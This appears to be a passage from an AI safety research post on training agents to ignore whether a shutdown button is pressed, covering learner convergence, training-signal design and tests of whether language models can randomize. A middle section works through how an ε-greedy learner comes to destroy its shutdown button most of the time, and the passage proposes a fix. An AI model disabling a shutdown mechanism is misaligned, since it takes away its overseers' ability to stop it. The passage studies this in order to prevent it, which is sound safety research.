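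A ratifiable policy always exists when rewards change continuously with the policy, but a learner may not reach one. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and survives only if Death has gone to the other one. Death knows the agent's policy but not its coin tosses. The payoffs are the same as in the choice between shutting down and making 10 paperclips, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except when it occasionally explores at random, can't converge to this policy because it never mixes two actions equally.

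Learners that use logit choice and slowly lower the temperature do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of the game in which one city is less deadly and the solution is to go there two thirds of the time. They let the temperature fall as $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of rounds so far. They ran each setting at least 20,000 times for 5,000 rounds, and used 510,000 runs per setting for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.55, where the slope of the success rate changed abruptly. The learners reliably found the solution if the temperature fell slowly enough.

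Slow cooling doesn't always make learners converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy is to randomize equally, but where a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They proved that logit learners almost surely never converge to it. They suspect the same of a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent, where a win gives 1 and a loss gives −10. In five runs of this game with slow cooling, the policies kept changing. In another five runs, ε-greedy learners switched between actions in ever longer cycles. Ten runs of one game are modest evidence, and the theorems don't cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and are common in training language models.

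### Holding the channel fixed in training

A shutdown button normally responds to what the agent does, so designers would have to change the training signal to make the agent ignore that response. Following the definition, they could run the current policy twice. In the first run, they record whether people press the button. In the second, they fix the button in that state whatever the agent does and reward the agent with the resulting utility. The agent's expected reward then equals its pseudo-utility.

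This requires a simulator or some other way to set the button from outside. The learner must also update only on the action from the second run, or it will be rewarded for choosing a convenient channel. If the first run uses a fixed reference policy instead, as in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, the channel distribution stays the same throughout training.

Some learners end up destroying the button even with the correct training signal. One example is an ε-greedy learner that explores in 1 percent of rounds and estimates each action's value by its average past reward. While it is destroying the button, the button is almost always unpressed, so the learner gets 9 for destroying the button and 10 on the rare occasions when it tries making paperclips. Eventually its estimate for making paperclips passes its estimate for destroying the button, and it switches. The first run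 then also makes paperclips, so people press the button and the second run earns 0. Its estimate for making paperclips drops, and the learner goes back to destroying the button. It needs roughly nine successful experiments to make up for each failure, so it destroys the button about 99 percent of the time.

The theorems of Bell and colleagues allow this because the policy never converges. Each estimate mostly reflects the button state that prevails when the agent takes that action, so the learner ends up comparing real utilities again. (It can also get stuck pressing the button itself, depending on its early experiments.)

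The remedy is to compare all the actions against the same button states. In a simulator, designers can score all four actions in every round and average each action's scores. Destroying the button then always averages at least half a paperclip less than the best action, so the learner takes it only when exploring. This works whether or not the policy converges, but it needs a lot of computing time when the agent has many actions or each one is slow to evaluate.

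### Whether language models can randomize

Many solutions require randomization, which an agent built on a language model has to carry out. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Foster multiplied one of the first player's prizes by 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, the first player should still choose each action with equal probability, whatever the multiplier, because that player's probabilities have to keep the opponent indifferent.

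When they reasoned before answering, all six models instead favored the action with the larger prize for themselves. At the highest multiplier, they chose it in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, close to the 96 percent that an earlier experiment found in people. Many could work out the equilibrium. Foster read 16 replies by Gemma 4, and in all of them the model worked out the equilibrium, then argued for a single action. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had also found that models could work out the right strategy but failed to carry it out.

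Foster also told the models which probabilities to use, from 1 to 99 percent, to separate choosing probabilities from acting on them. The table gives the average error in percentage points for models with reasoning switched on. The randomizer was a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1.

| Model | Stated probabilities, no randomizer | Stated probabilities, with randomizer | Matching pennies, with randomizer |
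|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

Because the samples were finite, even perfect randomization would have shown an error of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others on the stated probabilities. So the tool almost entirely solved the problem of carrying out a given mixture. It helped less when the models had to choose the mixture themselves, partly because some didn't use it. Gemma 4 requested a random number in only 7 percent of its decisions at the two higher multipliers. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied their past choices could still earn about 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff.

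Showing the models their previous choices didn't make them random either. When told to choose both actions equally often, five of the six came within about five points of the right average, but by switching actions in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences of ten decisions contained exactly five of each action.

These failures could matter for a channel-ignoring agent, though not always for its safety. When told to choose between two actions with equal probability and given no randomizer, GPT-6 Luna took the action named in the instruction 84 percent of the time. If that action were making 10 paperclips and the other were shutting down, its regret would be 57 percent of the payoff range, but it would never destroy the button. The danger is greater if the intended policy includes a harmful action at low probability. When Nemotron answered without reasoning,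 it took the named action 56 percent of the time even when told to take it 1 percent of the time. Designers can avoid this problem by using ordinary software to pick the action at random and giving the model only the result.
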